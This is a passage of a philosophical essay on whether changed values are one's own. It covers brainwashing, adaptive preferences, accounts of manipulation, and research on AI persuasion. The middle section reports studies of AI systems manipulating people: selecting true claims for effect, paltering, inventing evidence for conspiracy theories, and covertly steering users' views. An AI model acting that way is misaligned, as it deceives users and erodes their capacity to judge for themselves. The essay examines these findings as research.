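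Weimer notices that Alice's craving no longer counts as compelled under Mele's finished theory, because nothing bypassed her judgement when she set out to become an addict. This is so however stuck she is. He recommends a separate condition for keeping a value, in addition to the one for acquiring it.

### Agents with no past

A theorist who thinks history matters could require the right sort of past or merely forbid the wrong sort. The difference matters for someone with no past, such as Mele's Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them. Nobody bypassed her in giving her these values, because she didn't exist before she had them. Mele thinks that if she is possible, she could own her values from the first moment.

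A person who appeared from nowhere may not be possible. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's view, such a creature would have no thoughts, because thoughts get their content from past dealings with the world. Mele therefore offers a second case, about beings he calls minutelings. Scientists grow a human body that has never been conscious and give it a copy of some real person's psychology, including false memories. It wakes, makes one decision and dies within the minute. Mele says he doesn't know whether it is responsible for that decision. Because he can't rule out that it is, he claims only that certain histories *remove* responsibility, not that a person needs any history to be responsible.

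John Fischer and Mark Ravizza require more. They hold that people become responsible partly by coming to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame, and that they must base this belief on suitable evidence. Mele tests this requirement with the example of Phil, a kind man whose philosophical views lead him to think that nobody deserves credit for anything. Surgeons secretly correct this belief overnight. The next morning Phil helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and for once feels that he deserves some credit. Few people would deny that he does, although his new belief did not come from his experience.

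In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä draw on Mele to argue that a robot would lack autonomy because engineers produced it, even if it had every capacity moral agency requires. Mele's caution about Athena complicates this argument. If the robot had no values before its engineers gave it some, they didn't overwrite any, and if it could revise the values they gave it, it would be much like Athena.

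### Sour grapes

A value can also fail to be a person's own when nobody has brainwashed them. In an old fable, a fox finds that he can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable to illustrate *adaptive preferences*, which people form by fitting their wants to their options. He thought these preferences were not autonomous, but he approved of *character planning*, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, and the two are awkwardly similar.

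Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, considers the differences Elster might have had in mind between the fox and the planner. The fox's change of heart has causes and is unconscious, but a planner's also has causes, and people come to want dinner by an unconscious process too. A third suggestion is that planners shape their desires to fit their higher-order ones. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. Her upbringing probably produced the higher-order wish, and her reluctance to wash the dishes may be more truly her own.

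Colburn's own diagnosis is *covert influence*, which occurs when the real explanation of a preference can explain it only while hidden from the person. If the fox realised that he had gone off grapes because they were out of reach, he couldn't go on rejecting them for being sour. Colburn's example is a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. Once the audience know this, they must find some other reason for wanting ice cream or disown the craving. (Aylsworth notes that the famous experiment behind such stories was a hoax, but the example doesn't depend on it.) Mara's job may have influenced her in the same way. She might be able to hold her view sincerely only while she doesn't suspect that her salary explains it.

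This seems right about the fox. It fits less well with some cases that worry feminist philosophers, because in those the explanation is in plain view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed with a violent husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women who depend on men have to put up with it. She could have told anyone who asked why she stayed. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife wears what her husband likes, moves house for his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She seems entirely wholehearted, so by Frankfurt's test her value would be her own. Ann Cudd describes "deformed desires", where oppressed people come to want what oppresses them and lose interest in things they would otherwise have wanted.

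Feminists disagree about whether such values belong to the people who hold them. According to *procedural* theories, this depends only on how the person reflects. Friedman, who holds this view, argues that a woman could autonomously stay with an abusive husband if she had weighed the alternatives and rejected them. *Strongly substantive* theories rule out some values by their content, so that nobody can autonomously prefer to be subservient, however carefully she has thought about it. Weaker substantive theories require only attitudes such as self-respect.

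A strongly substantive theory gives the answer many people want about the Deferential Wife, but by becoming partly a content test. The butcher and the vegan from Mara's street would have to agree on which values are unacceptable before they could use it. Applying it can also be condescending. Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that this limits their education and freedom of movement, but they also value the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Anyone who says that these values can't be the women's own has to overrule their account of both what they lose and what they gain.

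### Nobody chose their upbringing

Mara's original ease with meat had a history too. She was served meat as a child, before she had any say in the matter. Her parents and teachers also gave her the standards she later applied when reading the books, such as a dislike of cruelty and some respect for evidence. If a value is hers only when she has assessed it by standards that are hers, then she must have assessed those standards by earlier ones, and so on back to infancy, when she had no standards.

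Cyr uses this regress to defend Frankfurt. If people ever act freely, their first free act must come from a character they didn't control. So lacking control over one's character can't be enough to make one unfree. Cyr applies this to a later and nastier example of Mele's, in which another Beth has worked for years to become a kind person. One night, manipulators replace her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys cruelty, and she wakes up and murders a neighbour. Cyr thinks she acts freely, but less freely than an ordinary adult would, much as a child does. He finds the same thought in Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man whose brain implant draws on records of 4,000 dead men can adjust his own tastes, and uses this to fall in love. At first the love seems fake to him, but then he reflects that everybody's feelings come from ancestors they never chose.

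Matheson, in *Towards a structural ownership condition on moral responsibility*, offers another theory that doesn't depend on history. It holds that people own a mental state if it belongs to a coherent set of mental states or is based partly on such a set. Christman had already objected to theories of this general kind that coherence doesn't rule out manipulation, since brainwashers could condition someone so thoroughly that her whole life cohered around their instructions.

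Historical theorists have several answers to the regress. Christman grants that "no person is self-made", and his conditions don't require that a person choose her influences, only that she would not resist them on reflection. That avoids an infinite series of choices, but her upbringing still supplies the standards she reflects with. Mele forbids certain histories instead of requiring one. Beth had built a character, and the manipulators destroyed it. A baby has not yet built a character, so parents who give her a first set of values don't destroy one. Mele also denies that somebody must be responsible for how a person turned out. According to Information Philosopher, he made this point in reply to Daniel Dennett, who had attributed to him the principle that if no one else is responsible for your condition, you are.

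Young children are a test case for this answer, because they have some values but hardly a character of their own making. Michael McKenna thinks it is "dumb luck" which values they start with, so it makes no difference whether parents or manipulators supplied them. He thinks the content of the values matters instead at that age, since some values are bad enough to impair a child's moral agency. Mele asks us to imagine Mickey, a nice little boy just old enough to bear a bit of responsibility. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and in the morning he is gleefully unkind to a playmate. Blaming him seems unfair, although he had never been responsible for his nicer values either. Mele points out that Mickey had already learned from the results of his behaviour and adjusted some of it, which gave him a little control over what he valued. Ishtiyaque Haji reaches a similar position.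 He says a person can be responsible without having a past, but if she has one, it must be of a suitable kind, and the requirements differ for children and adults.

These replies explain fairly well what is wrong with overwriting somebody's values, but they are much less helpful for a girl whose parents raise her in a cult from birth, because she had no earlier values to lose. Dennett asked how we are to tell good education from propaganda and brainwashing, since educators also design their dealings with children to produce a certain sort of person. Checking whether earlier values were overwritten doesn't answer his question. It also favours whichever values a person had first. Mara's childhood tolerance of meat passes almost automatically, while her later objection to it has to be justified.

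### A value can be one's own and still be wrong

Favouring the earlier value makes some sense if the question is whether someone has taken Mara's character away from her, but not if it is whether eating animals is wrong. In Mele's story, Chuck tortured animals as a boy and sometimes felt guilty about it, so he set out to rid himself of the guilt and succeeded. His cruelty is his own by nearly any historical standard. Mele also imagines Mike, a little rascal who receives Mickey's kind values in his sleep and is good to a playmate the next day. Mele is strongly disinclined to give Mike credit for this, even though his new values are better than his old ones.

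Whether a conviction is a person's own is also a separate question from whether her holding it is evidence that it is true. If Mara took her drug knowing what it would do, her conviction may be fully her own, but its likelihood ratio is 1, so it is no evidence. Now suppose that a court had instead sent her to work with the animals as a punishment, and that she had objected every day. She would fail Christman's first condition, but she may also have learned a good deal about how much a goat minds being hurt. A friend wondering whether to give up meat would do better to ask her than to ask the Mara who took the drug.

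## What separates manipulation and optimized persuasion from argument?

The chatbot is the hardest of Mara's five cases to judge, because it changed her mind by talking to her. She could read every message, argue back, and close the laptop whenever she wanted. If something was wrong with those evenings, it has to do with how the chatbot chose what to tell her. People usually call this kind of suspect influence *manipulation*.

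The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) distinguishes global manipulation, which replaces most of a person's values at once, from the much more familiar ordinary kind. Beth's brainwashers practised global manipulation. For an ordinary case, suppose Irving wants Tonya to do something and has failed to persuade her with reasons. He might make her feel guilty, sulk until she gives in, exaggerate the benefits, or make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. These tactics are neither force nor honest argument. Philosophers have tried to work out what they have in common, but every answer so far has run into counterexamples.

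### Four accounts of manipulation

Some philosophers hold that manipulation *bypasses reason*, much as Mele thought the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. That fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it working. Taken literally, though, it implies that Irving doesn't manipulate Tonya, because she goes on deliberating under every one of his tactics. It also implies that a politician with no religion doesn't manipulate devout voters when he quotes scripture to them. He depends on their ability to reason, since he needs them to infer that he shares their values.

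A looser version, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily notice. But a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative without hiding anything. An even looser definition, which includes any influence that isn't rational, would count showing people photographs of smokers' lungs or wearing a suit to a job interview as manipulation.

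On the *trickery* account, which Robert Noggle developed, manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by talking him into groundless jealousy. The nagging teenager is a counterexample to this account too, because his parents can give in without acquiring a false belief or misplaced feeling.

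Supporters of this account also disagree about whose standards apply. Some say the manipulator must think the reasons he offers are bad, while others say the reasons must actually be bad. The second version is partly a content test, because applying it to Mara requires first deciding whether the arguments against meat are any good.

The *pressure* account fits the teenager's case well. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. He could refuse, so the doctor hasn't coerced him, but she hasn't convinced him either. Mara's job might have pressured her in the same way. Iago is the counterexample to this account, because he puts no pressure on Othello. Several philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, but that leaves it unclear why we have a single word for both.

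Michael Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that the trickery account fails in the most important cases. He has proposed that manipulators are distinguished by indifference. They want to have an effect, and they choose their methods without regard to whether those methods show the other person good reasons. This describes Iago and the teenager, as well as someone who tells the truth only because it works.

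The job applicant in her suit is also a difficult case for this account. She chose the suit for its effect and probably never asked whether it was a good reason to hire her, yet few people would accuse her of manipulating the panel. Klenk's defenders could reply that everyone on the panel knows why applicants wear suits. But then indifference alone isn't enough for manipulation, and what the other person knows also matters.

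### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many of these definitions assume that the manipulator has intentions. Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as a person who knowingly passes off bad reasons as good ones. Radim Belohrad says that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones. The pressure account usually involves someone applying pressure on purpose. It is hard to say whether a chatbot intends anything, and the company behind it may have intended only that people keep using it. If the chatbot has no intentions and the company had only that one, there is no manipulator in Mara's case under these definitions, however the messages affected her.

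Hidden influence doesn't require intentions, because it depends on what the target knows. Indifference doesn't require them either if we define it by how messages are selected. The chatbot's messages were selected without regard to whether they were good reasons.

Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, divide the problem into four parts:

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so would increase its reward during training. A recommendation system, for example, could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.
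- **Intent.** A system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
- **Covertness.** Influence is covert to the extent that people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm.** The influence leaves people worse off.

An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system may never learn to exploit it. The definition of intent is deliberately minimal and doesn't require an inner life. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a proposal for defining manipulation in European law, adopts this definition because the law prohibits techniques used "purposefully". On this reading, intent distinguishes a systematic pattern of influence from an accident.

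Mara's chatbot clearly had an incentive. Whether it had intent depends on whether it planned its conversations or had merely acquired habits that worked. It argued openly but was covert about how it chose its arguments. Harm is the most awkward of the four, because deciding whether the chatbot harmed Mara means judging her new view by its content.

Secrecy can apply to different things, so covertness may not be the easiest of the four to check. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the tactics of AI accounts that researchers had secretly placed in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum's members could read every argument but didn't know that a machine had written it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a useful sign of manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

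### True messages, chosen for their effect

Suppose the chatbot never told Mara anything false. It had thousands of true statements about farming to choose from, and it picked the ones that had moved people like her. Each one gave her some sort of reason to give up meat. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By these definitions, the chatbot might have persuaded Mara rather than manipulated her.

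The trouble is that a set of true statements can support a conclusion or not, depending on how somebody chose them. Imagine that you want to know whether a coin is fair or lands heads 70% of the time. You watch the first ten tosses and see ten heads. The likelihood ratio in favour of the biased coin is

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 29.$$

Imagine somebody tosses the coin a thousand times in another room, then tells you about ten of the heads. Every report is true, but a fair coin would also have produced far more than ten heads, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and you have learned nothing. The ten reports are the same in both cases, but the rule for selecting them has changed.

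Mara's chatbot was in the other room. It could tell her how little space a battery hen has. If a meat company had deployed it, it could have told her just as accurately that some hillsides can feed sheep but can't grow wheat. Either side could fill a year of evenings with true statements about farming.

Selecting for effect can't be enough to discredit an influence, because everybody who argues does it. Barristers leave out what hurts their clients, charities choose the most affecting photograph, and the writers of Mara's books presumably cut whatever bored their editors. But these cases differ in degree from the chatbot's. A barrister faces an opponent, in front of a jury that knows what barristers are for. A writer has little idea which paragraph will convince which reader, and mostly relies on the arguments that convinced her. At least one person has therefore judged the reasons she gives,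 whereas the chatbot's selection is based only on a measurement of what worked.

### What being persuaded is worth

Likelihood ratios can put a number on the difference. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false. In ordinary argument, let true claims persuade 60% of the people who hear them and false claims 20%. Then let an optimizer, which has tested its messages on a great many people, persuade 75% when the claim is true and 70% when it is false. Anyone who finds herself persuaded should reason as follows:

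$$\text{ordinary argument: } \frac{60}{20} = 3, \text{ so } \frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%$$

$$\text{optimizer: } \frac{75}{70} \approx 1.07, \text{ so } \frac{1.07}{1.07+1} \approx 52\%$$

Suppose a hundred people hear a true claim and another hundred hear a false one. Ordinary argument convinces 60 of the first group and 20 of the second, while the optimizer convinces 75 and 70. The optimizer spreads the true belief more widely than argument does, but it spreads the false one almost as widely, and nobody can tell from the strength of her own conviction which group she is in. Remaining unconvinced by the optimizer is also only weak evidence that the claim is false. It happens to 25 people in the first group and 30 in the second, so someone who began at even odds would lower her probability that the claim is true only to about 45%.

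None of this requires a lie. The 70% could consist entirely of people who heard true statements selected like the ten heads.

Mara might object that she has more to go on than the fact that she changed her mind, since she can go back over the arguments and see whether they hold up. This is a good reply when she can check them independently, for instance by looking up how farmers keep hens. It is weaker when she has only her sense that an argument is strong, because the chatbot selected its messages to produce that sense. Rereading the arguments also won't show her the messages the chatbot left out.

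### How much does the truth help?

The percentages above are invented, but researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AI systems are and whether being right gives them an advantage. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word persuasive message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive when GPT-4.5 did. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

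One part of this work resembles Mara's chatbot. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a given reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. On open-source models this added 2.3 points to the effect, enough to make a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the message to the individual mattered much less, adding at most one point.

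Giving people a lot of information was the most persuasive single strategy. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

A later experiment on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026), supports the view that these conversations work by giving people apparent reasons. Researchers told an AI to talk people out of a conspiracy belief in several different ways. When it had to do so without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points on a 100-point scale. None of the other versions differed credibly from the standard one, and in one of them belief fell by 10.3 points. Telling people that the AI meant to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, so at least in this setting the persuasion didn't depend on a hidden purpose.

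The bypassing account may not count AI persuasion as manipulation, because the participants seem to have responded to what looked like evidence, as people ordinarily should. But they seem to respond in much the same way when the evidence is bad.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between these shifts was not statistically significant. GPT-4o with its normal safeguards gave similar results. An automated fact-check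 rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so on average the AI had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth.

Large shifts were more common among people who heard the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16% of them moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. If we treat the theories as false, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Someone who knew only that an AI had moved her that far could then be about 70% confident that it was arguing for the truth, compared with 52% for the invented optimizer. But Costello and colleagues noticed the pattern only after the fact, and it doesn't apply to the smaller shifts that most people made.

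The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The AI remained about as good at talking people out of conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but when it argued for them, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. Part of this change came from conversations in which the AI failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it kept nearly two-thirds of its effect without the instruction, and only 5.9% of its checkable claims were clearly false. It seems to have done this by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The researchers call this *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. So requiring accuracy helps a good deal, but it doesn't remove the problem of the ten heads.

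The fourth experiment compared newer models and this time allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. The likelihood ratio of an AI's persuasion therefore depends partly on its developers' choices. A person who changed her mind after talking to GPT-5.2 would have better evidence than someone who changed hers equally far after talking to Grok 4.

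### Better than the best human persuaders

The ways we cope with salesmen may not be enough for AI systems, which can be more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. The toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on how the AI had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

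The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. That limit reduced the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large shifts in opinion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate. These results suggest that a well-informed liar would be about as persuasive in these conversations as a well-informed honest person, giving a ratio near 1.

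These shifts had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A change of values has to last, so most of the shifts in these experiments would not count as one.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models encourage 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. In the second of two studies, the conversations increased signing by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Where people felt they had learned more, their opinions moved further, but they were no more likely to sign. Giving people many facts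 about the issue worked least well of eight strategies, which included asking people to plan when they would act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

Those methods resemble Irving's more than a seminar's. But they mainly affected people who already supported the cause. Getting someone to act on a value she already holds is different from giving her a new one, and may even help her live as she thinks she should.

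### Persuasion outside the laboratory

All these studies paid people to sit down and talk. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

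Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a question with two possible answers, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into open conversations.

The result is also a reason not to judge how much an influence matters by whether it is secret. The secret chatbot hardly changed anyone, while the open one changed many people in a single sitting, so a test for hidden influence would flag only the less effective chatbot. However, the two differed in more than secrecy, because the secret chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas the open one had the person's attention from the start.

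Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, thinks attention explains why laboratory results haven't shown up in politics. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. Republican groups paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising, but polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. That counts against a large effect, though it doesn't rule out a small one, since many other things move voters.

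Voters' limited attention protects them from a campaign they never asked to hear from. It protects Mara much less, because she opened the conversation herself most evenings for a year. None of the experiments here followed anyone through that much willing exposure to a chatbot that was trying to change them. One exposed people to occasional remarks about economic policy over eight weeks, and another used a single nine-minute chat.

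Most of these studies measured opinions about policies and beliefs about conspiracies, which can change without affecting anything a person cares about deeply. Teng and colleagues' small experiment on moral ratings came closer to measuring values.

### Philosophy optimized to persuade

Costello and colleagues could tell which of their AIs was arguing for the truth because conspiracy theories involve facts that researchers can check. Nobody can run an automated fact-check on whether eating animals is wrong, so an equivalent experiment on moral arguments would have to start by assuming which side is right.

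The computer scientist Wei Dai has worried that AI systems may learn to produce convincing philosophical arguments well before anyone knows how to make them produce correct ones. Developers can train a system to convince people by asking them what they think before and after they encounter its arguments. Training it to be right would require many philosophical questions with agreed answers, which are missing for the questions that matter most. The result could be many impressive moral arguments with a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that people would be about as likely to find them convincing whether or not their conclusions were true. Because people use their moral views to judge later arguments, a moral mistake acquired this way could also be harder to undo than a mistaken belief about the moon landings.

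One reply is that AI can argue the other side too. If one system gives Mara the best case against meat, another can give her the best case for it, and she can choose between them. There is some evidence that this helps. In the first of Costello and colleagues' experiments, people heard an AI argue for a conspiracy theory, then learned that it had misled them and talked to another AI that rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

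That correction had two advantages that Mara's second chatbot would lack. It could rebut particular falsehoods, and the researchers running it knew which side was right. If the first chatbot has told Mara only true things, the second has no falsehoods to rebut. One optimizer might also be better than the other, and if people respond to the sheer number of claims, the side that can afford the better system could win regardless of how strong its case is.

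Even a debate between evenly matched systems might not settle much. Suppose a second person goes into the room with the coin and reports ten tails. You now have ten heads and ten tails, all genuine, but you still don't know whether the coin is fair, since a fair coin or a biased one would have supplied both lists. You would learn far more from the total number of heads and tails. An opposing system is useful if it makes the first one reveal what it left out. An argument about the ethics of meat has no complete record like this, but Mara could still ask what the chatbot had been rewarded for, and whether it could have made an equally convincing case for eating meat.

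## Do societies change their values through argument or through incentives and power?

Suppose that over sixty years, the share of adults in Mara's country who agree with her that eating animals is wrong rises from one in twenty to three in four. Some of them read the books, some work for employers who expect the view, some learned it at school, and many first took an interest when substitutes became cheaper than beef. A historian could recover the books, the school syllabus and the prices, but not what several million people were thinking, because hardly anybody asked at the time. Anyone judging the country's change by its causes would have to do so without knowing how much each cause contributed.

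### When power produces its own approval

The philosopher Bernard Williams held that a state owes each of its subjects a justification of its power that they can accept. Keeping order is not enough, since a tyranny can do that by frightening people. But a state that runs the schools and the newspapers can also produce the acceptance. Williams therefore added a test, the *critical theory principle*, under which people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance.

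Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads the principle as a ban on circular reasoning. For example, pupils might think their society is just because their instructors say so, and trust their instructors because a just society appointed them. If they cannot independently check on the instructors, each belief rests on the other. Williams thought that if someone discovers that power is "the sole reason" she accepts a moral claim, she has no reason to keep accepting it.

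The name comes from the critical theory of the Frankfurt School, a group of mostly German social theorists. Raymond Geuss reconstructed their method in *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981). On his account, the critic starts from what people already believe, rather than from an outside theory of justice, and asks which of those beliefs they would find unacceptable after proper reflection, free of the distortions that power introduces. Williams similarly imagined disadvantaged people asking themselves a series of questions about their situation. He wanted a theory of error rather than a theory of moral truth, which makes his principle a process test. If peasants are content because they have fitted their wants to what their lords allow, the lords can't cite that contentment in their own defence.

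The word "sole" matters because people can later find independent reasons for a belief they were taught. Most people first heard that slavery is wrong from a parent or a state school, and some would think otherwise if the school had taught otherwise. But they can now give reasons that don't depend on trusting the school. Someone who was taught at school that heaven chose the royal family may have no other reason to believe it.

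Aytac objects that Williams's principle can discount people's acceptance of a ruler even when nobody dominates them. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a minority, and the majority comes to feel a bond with her. This is psychologically plausible, because experiments suggest that people favour their own group even when the groups are divided on trivial grounds. The majority now accepts her claim to rule only because of that bond. Her power produced this acceptance, so the principle discounts it, even though she coerced only the minority. Aytac compares the majority to someone who hears that the police have arrested a violent man and then grows careless about walking home at night. Police power has given her an unwarranted belief without coercing her.

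One could reply that the ruler has deprived the insiders of an unbiased view. Aytac answers that people are deprived of something in the political sense only if somebody else has more of it, and the ruler is probably as biased as her followers. He would amend the principle so that it discards acceptance only when the power was also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept. The amended principle would still discard acceptance produced by indoctrination or censorship.

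The amendment is a reasonable way to tell when a state dominates its subjects, but as a test of values it discards useful information. The insiders would have approved of any ruler who favoured them over a minority, whether or not she deserved it, so their approval is almost no evidence that she did (its likelihood ratio is about 1). Aytac himself treats their approval as a cognitive bias.

### Winning without winning an argument

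Williams also described what a good history would look like. In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan examines his account because she thinks it too quickly dismisses what she calls *genealogical anxiety*, the fear that a belief or value will lose its standing once we learn the accidents that produced it. Williams associated this fear with the weariness of nineteenth-century Europe. But Srinivasan finds thinking that provokes it in Greek writers from the sixth century BCE, in the Buddha and in the Muslim theologian al-Ghazali, and notes that many who used it hoped to overturn something.

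Williams calls the history of a change in outlook *vindicatory* if holders of both the old outlook and the new one have "reason to recognize the transition as an improvement". In his example from physics, Einstein's theory explains the observations that had supported Newton's and shows why Newton's theory works so well at everyday speeds. A follower of Newton therefore has reasons of her own to welcome the change.

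Williams thought that liberalism has no history of beating its rivals in argument. A French nobleman of 1780 might have believed that a proper society has ranks, with each person owing duties to those above. Liberals could have beaten him in argument only if both sides shared some aim, such as freedom or reason, that liberal ideas served better. Williams saw little sign that they did. He concluded that liberal ideas had won, "but not necessarily as having won an argument". We can still call the nobleman wrong, but only by standards he rejected, and Williams wondered whether doing so was worthwhile.

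He didn't think this should trouble liberals. The history that produced liberalism also produced the people who hold it, so they could never have chosen among all possible outlooks from a standpoint outside them all. In his view, they can accept the outlook as theirs without claiming that history has vindicated it.

Srinivasan's objection is that Williams sets science an easier test than ethics. For physics, he is satisfied that followers of *one* earlier theory had reason to accept the new one. For liberalism, he seems to require this of *every* rival outlook. The results look different if we apply both standards to both subjects:

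| Change | Do the holders of at least one rival outlook have reason to accept it? | Do the holders of every rival outlook? |
|---|---|---|
| To modern physics | Yes: followers of Newton | No: people who explain nature by the supernatural |
| To a liberalism that opposes empire | Yes: liberals who had supported empire | No: defenders of the old French order |

Science and liberalism pass the easier test but fail the harder one. Srinivasan suspects that this limited defense may be the only one available for either.

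The harder standard therefore can't separate good changes from bad, because no change meets it. The easier one is more useful than it seems if we apply it one step at a time. The nobleman of 1780 had no reason to accept universal suffrage, but he may have had reasons to accept fairer courts. People used to fair courts may have had reasons to want a say in the laws, and so on down to the present. A series of such steps could be reasonable even though the people at the start and the end could not persuade each other. But many people also join cults by small steps, so the reason for each step must be good, not merely seem good at the time.

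Williams's condition also concerns the reasons people *had*, which may not be what changed their minds. A revolutionary could have had an excellent argument that the nobleman ought to have accepted, but killed him instead of trying to persuade him.

### Did people reason their way there?

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argue in *A Better Ape* (2022) that *consistency reasoning* has changed the values of whole societies. In this kind of reasoning, a person who makes different moral judgements about two cases learns that they are alike in every respect she considers relevant. Because people dislike treating like cases differently, she gives up whichever judgement is harder to defend. For example, if Mara thinks it is wrong to hurt dogs but fine to hurt pigs, and then learns that pigs suffer in much the same way, she has to revise one of those judgements.

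Logically, she could instead decide that dogs don't matter either. But Kumar and Campbell think that when people have accurate beliefs about other groups and the harms those groups suffer, they usually revise their values towards inclusion and equality. They use this to explain the abolition of slavery and the decline of racism and homophobia, among other changes. They also expect changes reached through reasoning to outlast those that come from fashion or famous supporters.

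If moral reasoning caused some of the largest moral changes in history, those changes would do well on a process test. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (Rehren and Blunden, 2024) reviews the evidence and concludes that nobody knows whether it did.

Kumar and Campbell's evidence for the general claim that consistency reasoning changes minds comes from three papers, all about trolley cases. In one, by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, people judged both pushing someone and pulling a switch. Those who saw the pushing case first were more likely to rate the two alike. Kumar and Campbell infer that these people noticed no relevant difference between the cases and made their answers match.

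Rehren and Blunden point out that the experiments never tested for this, and that psychologists have other explanations for the result, such as that people may carry over the causal structure of the first case to the second. The effect was also small. Seeing the pushing case first moved the average rating of the switch case by half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas abolition required people to go from thinking slavery was just to thinking it was unjust. Small shifts could add up if people reasoned about morality often and the shifts lasted, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that has measured either. In a review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection in general, most found no significant effect on moral judgement.

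Even if consistency reasoning did explain the order effects, they would be a poor reason to trust it. A person's verdict on the switch depends partly on which story she read first, and the order has no bearing on whether pulling the switch is right.

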